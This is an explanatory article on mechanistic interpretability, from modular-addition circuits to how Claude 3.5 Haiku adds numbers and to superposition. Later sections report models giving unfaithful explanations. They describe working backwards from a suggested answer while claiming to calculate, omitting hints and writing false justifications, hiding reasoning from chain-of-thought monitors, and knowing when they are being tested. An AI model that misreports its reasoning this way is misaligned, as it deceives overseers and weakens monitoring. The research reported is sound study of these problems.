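They then checked whether the network applies the trigonometric identity for cos(w(a + b)). If it does, its hidden layer should produce cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) in equal amounts with opposite signs. For frequency 14, the amounts were 44.6 and −43.6. The identities accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each of the ten quantities the rule needs, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies. The formula for the final score accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores, 113 for each pair of inputs.

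Ablations gave the strongest evidence. Switching off any one of the five frequencies in the scores raised the network's error sharply, while switching off any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers switched off everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. When they removed the ten quantities from the hidden layer's output, the network did worse than if it had scored all 113 answers equally. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

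These tests are stricter than checking a circuit's answers, because the formulas must also match what happens at several points inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found similar rules when they varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of data used for training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator that does the sums with pictures.

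The account still has gaps. The other 79 neurons fit a single-frequency formula less well. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### What the rule shows about training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could trace how it formed during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. The rule then formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but the network's answers showed almost no sign of it, and performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance jumped only in the next phase, when weight decay, a part of the training procedure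 that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such tracking most completely.

Recovering the rule does not explain why training produces it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had not fully explained why training on these sums produces waves at all.

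### A rule that people can follow but don't use

To add 5 and 4 with a modulus of 7, a person might get 9 and subtract 7, or count up four from 5, returning to 0 after 6. The network, which uses a modulus of 113, multiplies sines and cosines at five frequencies and scores all 113 possible answers, without first computing the ordinary sum. No one is taught to add this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to adding on several clocks at once, each turning at a different speed. The comparison makes the rule easier to picture, but it doesn't describe how people add in their heads.

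The network and a person therefore compute the same function with different algorithms. Anyone with a calculator and some school trigonometry can still apply the network's rule and predict its answers, so the rule is not opaque, even though it differs from the one people use.

### Clock and Pizza

Other networks that add perfectly may follow a different rule. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the rule described above. They noted that it has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They then trained networks with a modulus of 59 and fixed the attention so that it only averaged the two embeddings.

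These networks learned another method, which the researchers called the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards the 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards the 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every total has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the total from the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

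The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. The Pizza's scores reflect this weakness:

score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 7 and the same two frequencies as before, both rules correctly choose 2 for 5 + 4 and for 6 + 3. The Pizza gives the right answer a score of 1.52 for 5 + 4 and 1.12 for 6 + 3, and its best wrong answers score 0.42 and 0.36. The Clock gives the right answer 2.00 and the best wrong answer 0.40 for both sums.

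Zhong and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the rules. The first compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses should match under the Pizza, which only averages the embeddings, but generally not under the Clock. The similarity between the responses was 99% in a typical network with fixed attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. The second test measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

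As the researchers gradually restored attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to run both at once. Many networks did neither, since only 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their definition of a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have come close to meeting it. Even so, the famous recovered rule may describe only a minority of the networks they trained.

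The Pizza account was also incomplete. Yip and colleagues examined a whole fixed-attention network, without isolating its circles, and found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fits better because weaker waves at twice the main frequencies boost the right answer where the Pizza is weak. Although the network averages its inputs as a Pizza does, its final scores look more like a Clock's.

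### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these rules are versions of a single one. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder leaves a short list of possible numbers, and only 10 is on both lists.

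The theorem applies only when the modulus splits into suitable factors, so it does not apply to 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a group of likely answers. The worked example above shows how this could work. The frequency-1 column is positive for 1, 2 and 3, and the frequency-2 column is positive for 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

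They found neurons that fit this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the plain networks, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. They also proved that, if neurons behave as simple waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. The number of frequencies in the trained networks followed the same logarithmic relationship.

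The evidence for a common template seems good, but a template doesn't specify many of the steps. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. On that description, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one plan, and Zhong and colleagues could still be right that one multiplies where the other averages. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. These networks are tiny and researchers can inspect every weight, yet two years after the Pizza paper specialists still disagreed about whether two of them run the same algorithm.

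Researchers disagreed more sharply about a related task, combining permutations (ways to reorder a list). McCracken and colleagues recount that one team proposed a general algorithm for networks trained on this task, but a second team reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found a different one. An explanation can therefore convince the people who found it and still be wrong.

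### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to test an explanation of a network is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a simpler task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The explanation was that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

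Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that uses the explanation can skip most of these operations, but it must assume that every part the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. Using part of the explanation, Gross and colleagues could guarantee 95% accuracy on average with about 34 million operations. Using more of it reduced the operations to about 2 million but lowered the guarantee to 70%.

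The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not exact. Each part of the network contains small irregularities that look like noise. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to include either a reason why they cancel or an allowance for the worst case, and the worst cases multiply from one part to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

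Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. They found that the hidden neurons of a Pizza network work like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the value needed for the score. The network's estimate was off by only 3% to 5%, but the best limits on this error that they could prove without trying every input were between 48% and 70%. A proof of this kind is good evidence that an explanation captures something real, but it does not rule out a different explanation that would support an equally good proof.

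### Several explanations that pass the same test

Many circuits in Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or networks passed the usual ablation test, and these networks are also relevant to a stricter test. In the stricter test, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at one of these places from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test should be harder to pass by luck, because it checks the steps as well as the answer.

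Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms on one small exclusive-or network, and both fitted it perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When the researchers widened the hidden layers of such networks from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect fits rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect fit.

Studies of language models suggest that the problem persists in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some with few parts in common must add up to nearly the same output. If the network scores its top answer well above the others, the small difference between these outputs does not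 change the answer.

Findings conflict on whether such circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to search for a circuit and found circuits that functioned differently. Uniqueness also seems to vary with the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

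The explanation of the modular addition network is better supported than those of the exclusive-or networks, because far fewer explanations can fit 1.4 million scores that follow one formula than can fit four input patterns. But the Pizza account also fitted its networks closely, and it still missed the weaker waves.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Some methods find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without allowing for the number that would pass by chance.

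The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. It tests whether the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Several patterns of activation passed the usual statistical threshold. A probe, a small program trained to guess the label from the activations, also had some success. The random network has no rule for judging reviews, but different words still produce different activations, and the probe can presumably learn from those. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in a network but doesn't show that the network uses it.

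The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights and see whether the trained one stands out. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test. Partly trained networks can serve the same purpose, and the modular addition work holds up well here. Nanda and colleagues applied their measurements throughout training and found that the five frequencies played no part during the memorising phase, so the method did not find the rule before the network had learned it.

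Random baselines catch false discoveries but don't show that a true explanation is the only one. Suppose two neurons both copy an input x, and the output turns on if either neuron is on. "The first neuron carries x" and "the second neuron carries x" are equally simple, and each passes a test that removes everything except the neuron it names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar case to show that we cannot always choose between explanations by preferring the simpler one. Switching off each neuron separately and then both together can help, because it shows that either one is enough.

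The paper also argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, though it does not dispute their view. This argument seems right, and most published circuits lack such evidence.

### From this network to large ones

Several things made modular addition unusually easy to study. Nanda and colleagues' network had one task and solved it with a single circuit, while large models contain many circuits for much harder tasks. The researchers could run every possible input, and they knew exactly what function the network computed. Nobody knows the exact function behind most of what a language model does. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models will require automated methods.

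Researchers also had the right mathematics for modular addition, and modular multiplication shows what can happen without it. Networks learn this task too, but when researchers looked for waves with the numbers in their usual order, they found every frequency in use and no clear rule. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the numbers needed a different order. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add their positions in this list (4 and 5, counting from 0) to get 9, subtract 6 because the list repeats every six places, and read off the number at position 3, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by their positions in such a list, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to multiply by adding positions,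 as on a clock.

The multiplication network had seemed opaque only because its investigators described it in the wrong terms. This is encouraging, since some large networks may follow simple rules that look opaque for the same reason. But mathematicians had worked out this reordering long before anyone trained a network, and there may be no such theory for most of what language models do. Even for modular addition, McCracken and colleagues cannot explain why adding a layer makes a plain network switch from using every frequency to using only a few. Language models also do arithmetic, but with neurons that serve many other purposes, and researchers who trace how these models add lack most of these advantages.

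## How a large language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. Finding out how it does this is harder than it was for networks that could only add, because the model uses the same neurons for everything else it writes about. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how they traced the calculation in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then asked the model how it had got the answer, and its explanation didn't match the traced calculation.

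### Tracing the sum with a replacement model

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one by one explains little. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons from different building blocks, which they call features. The second network has 30 million features, but a penalty in training keeps most of them off, so on average only 235 are active for each word or piece of a word. A person can often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. One feature, for example, is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

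The researchers replace the model's neurons with the features to get a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy. For a smaller language model, the copy's first choice of next word matched the original's about half the time. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the exact errors that the copy makes on it and take the attention patterns from the original. The corrected copy gives the same output as the original because they built it to, so the match doesn't show that the two take the same steps.

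The researchers next calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, delete the weak contributions, and group similar features by hand. This produces a diagram of the copy's calculation. To test whether the diagram also describes the original model, they suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

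### A rough size and a last digit

The diagram for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A third path estimates the size somewhat more precisely. In the last layers the paths combine to give 95.

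The two results together determine the sum, though neither is enough alone. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest is 85. In general, the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the sum. The schoolbook method needs a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. Here the size estimate already includes that 1, which puts the sum of 36 and 59 in the nineties instead of the eighties.

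The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A single neuron can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, for the same reason that it can't compute exclusive-or. Its weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it activates for both of the first two, it must also activate for at least one of the other two, even though neither equals 5.

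When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features in the original model, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 carries a 1. The size features hardly changed when the last-digit path was disrupted, which is better evidence against carrying.

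The model uses the same parts to add numbers when the text contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore hasn't just memorised 36 + 59 as a phrase.

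This sum is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining why attention moves information from one word to another.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of four language models with public weights and between 6 and 70 billion parameters. They found the components that matter for arithmetic by copying activations from one problem into another. These components accounted for 96% of the performance of Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough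 for arithmetic.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the result has a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these a heuristic. Each one raises the right answer's score only slightly, but their effects add up. The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic they had defined from examples. They counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic should cover, so the labels are approximate.

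Ablations support this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several applicable heuristics at once lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

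### Rotation on helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They found that the models' activations for a number a fit a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a increases, each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, which combines with the straight line traced by a itself to make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The circles work like the clocks in the small networks that learned modular addition, but with periods that suit decimal numbers.

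For 36 + 59, the circles give the following positions.

| Period T | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Possible sums from 0 to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The circle with period 100 is almost enough to determine the answer. As in modular addition, the other circles protect the answer from noise, which could otherwise turn 95 into 94 or 96.

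To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the helix values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 at the most effective layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations and 3.09 when they used a curve made of powers of that number. They found that attention moves the two helices to the end of the prompt, that layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They couldn't find out how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one, which is the central step of the algorithm, but they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities.

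### Whether the accounts conflict

The observations are mostly compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and, in the other, a neuron that activates near the peak of a wave with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues compared the features they found in Haiku with both accounts. They saw heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and they regard Haiku's size and last-digit paths as essentially low-precision and high-precision versions of the clock method. But some features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit the wave description.

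The conclusions are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is a single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark believe they have found one. They allow, however, that a model may use it alongside other methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes these as two camps and tries to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3-8B. It seems too early to choose between the two views while the step that would make the clock an algorithm is missing.

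### When there may be no short rule

For modular addition, recovering the rule meant finding one formula that described 1.4 million scores. If the bag of heuristics is the right account of how a large language model adds, a person can read each heuristic, but the rule is the sum of thousands of them, each with its own strength and exceptions.

The short rule "the model adds the numbers" predicts most of the answers but not the errors, which for GPT-J are about one sum in five. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B makes errors when too few heuristics apply to a problem. They found that slightly more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but that together they promoted the right answer less strongly. To predict an error, a person would therefore need to know the exact strengths of the neurons involved, and it would be easier to run the model.

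Nobody has ruled out a shorter description. The researchers chose the types of heuristic, and they acknowledge that the model's own categories may be different. Networks that multiply also seemed to follow no clear rule until someone listed the numbers in another order. But training doesn't have to produce a compact rule, and in Pythia the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a neater mechanism earlier or later in training, so a complete list of heuristics might be all there is to find.

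### The model's explanation of its own answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 and then for a brief explanation of how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

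The model's explanation is not faithful, because it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe the schoolbook method, and it learned to do them because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculation, and the model would presumably have given the same explanation if it had added by any other method.

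This is one exchange with one model, so it can't show that models have no access to their own workings. Researchers have since tested for such access directly. In the experiment described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they tell a model that they may insert a "thought" about some word into its activations, do so in half of the trials, and ask whether it notices anything and what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can answer accurately in tests of this kind, but not consistently.

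*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions that a model's report on its internal state must meet to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report inside the model, rather than through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not simply turn the state into words. Haiku's explanation of how it added the numbers does not meet the first condition, accuracy.

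Training can improve self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to give certain weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for preferences that nobody had trained into the models. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* casts doubt on much of the other evidence. In the tests it examined, a simple program given only the model's input did as well as the model, which suggests that the model could have worked out the answer from the question.

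*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) did not find introspection in models' judgements about grammar and wording. A model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, but mostly because similar models behave similarly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for computations shared by a model's decisions and its self-reports. The shared computations appeared suddenly, long after the model had learned to make the decisions well. This fits the idea that doing a task and describing how one does it are separate skills, and also suggests that the second can come to depend on the first.

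### How people add, and how they explain it

People also give confident explanations that don't match what they did. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases give reasons their culture makes plausible, rather than observing the causes of their behaviour. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same reasons. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's answer in a similar way.

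People's reports of how they do arithmetic are often more accurate than that. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler timed young children as they added small numbers. The average times fitted a theory that children always count up from the larger number. But when he asked the children after each sum how they had solved it, they reported using that method only 36% of the time. The theory predicted their times very well on those sums and badly on the rest. The reports therefore contained information about the steps the children used, and the rule that fitted the averages was wrong for most of the sums.

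Adults vary too. For 36 + 59, one person may add the tens first and another may add 60 and subtract 1, so carrying the 1 doesn't reliably describe how people add in their heads. Adults also seem to use partial checks like those found in Haiku. Krueger and Hallford showed in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong* (1984) that people reject a false sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. The participants judged answers rather than producing them, so the experiment doesn't show that people add by combining such checks. It does make the contrast between a human algorithm and a machine's heuristics less sharp than the schoolbook method suggests.

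### Whether demanding transparency of machines is a double standard

It may be unfair to expect machines to explain themselves reliably if people can't. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why judges and doctors face fewer demands to explain themselves than algorithms do.

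Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that these systems should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and both premises look doubtful.

Whether people or models are more transparent depends on the task and on what transparency means. Siegler's children gave informative reports of how they added, and Haiku did not. But researchers can switch off one of Haiku's features and run the same sum again, which they can't do with a child. The stockings study shows that some human explanations are worthless, but showing that people are generally no better than models at explaining themselves would require comparing the two on the same decisions.

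The second premise doesn't follow even if the first is true. Equal opacity in people and machines could be a reason to ask more of both. A model may also make the same decision for millions of people, so one hidden flaw could do far more harm than one biased official. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend higher standards for algorithms in certain situations.

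The charge is stronger against a careless comparison. Someone who dismisses Haiku's arithmetic as unlike human thought because Haiku explained it wrongly would have to say the same of the shoppers. But this does not make a network's rule any easier to recover. It also does not show that people and networks reason alike, since two systems can both give stock explanations while calculating in different ways.

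### Written reasoning as evidence

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, unlike Haiku's explanation, which came afterward. If a model writes that 6 + 9 = 15 and then uses the carried 1, it follows the schoolbook method at the level of the text.

The learned rule turns everything written so far into the next word, and the chain of thought is part of its output. A written step such as 6 + 9 = 15 doesn't show how the model got 15, which it may have done with a lookup feature or a bag of heuristics. A reader who had the rule could also work out what the model would do with a different question, which isn't possible from even a perfectly faithful chain of thought because it covers only one problem.

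A chain of thought can also misrepresent the calculation it appears to record. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and told it that someone had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the diagram showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. The true cosine (in radians) is about 0.76, close enough for 0.8 to pass as a rough estimate, but when the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. For the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it got 8 whatever they suggested.

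Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises research in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at the company measured how common such omissions are. They added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

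These percentages may understate how faithful the reasoning is. Exame also describes an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Another test is to cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that the results depend on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so no single percentage describes a model.

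The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that some models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, justifying each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it sometimes.

An unfaithful explanation can mislead a machine as well as a person. In a UK AI Security Institute simulation reported by Exame, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. The published figures don't include the number of records or a reason for the difference. In other studies, the written reasoning helped the checker.

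### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models' written reasoning may also be showing less of what they do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found them increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The study attributes the loss of transparency to the models' design and training and the wish to save computing costs, as well as to their greater ability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the change too, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

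Anthropic's evidence is about what its models leave out, not whether they leave out more than before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's activations into descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, these descriptions indicated that Claude knew it was being tested. The method also detected this awareness in tests where the model almost never wrote it down. A network also writes these descriptions, so they need the same checks as any other explanation.

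Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude to copy out a sentence while working out 3² − 2. Claude output only the sentence, but a tool for reading its activations detected arithmetic, then 9, then 7.

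## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

The researchers who traced Haiku's arithmetic replaced its neurons with features because they believed that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Much of that belief goes back to one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. The neuron is labeled 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things that look unrelated to a human.

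They considered whether the neuron was detecting something that cats and cars share, and concluded that it was not. A program had generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, and these showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious common element.

The team hoped to understand the whole network by labelling its neurons and following the weights between them. Polysemantic neurons make this harder. If 4e:55 has a large weight into a later neuron, the weight doesn't show whether the later neuron uses 4e:55 as evidence of cats or of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a significant barrier to the original project.

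### Five concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activation across several neurons, rather than to a single neuron. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

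One way to do this is to treat the two activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, allow them to be negative, and space the concepts evenly around a circle. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the concept's matching coordinate and adds the results.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading when only "dog" is present | Reading when "dog" and "heart" are present |
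|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| cup | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| tree | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is present, its reading is 1 and the next highest is 0.31. A later neuron with a bias of −0.4 would therefore respond to dogs but not to the other four concepts. When "dog" and "heart" are present together, their activations add up to exactly those of a weaker "apple", so the network wrongly detects an apple. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

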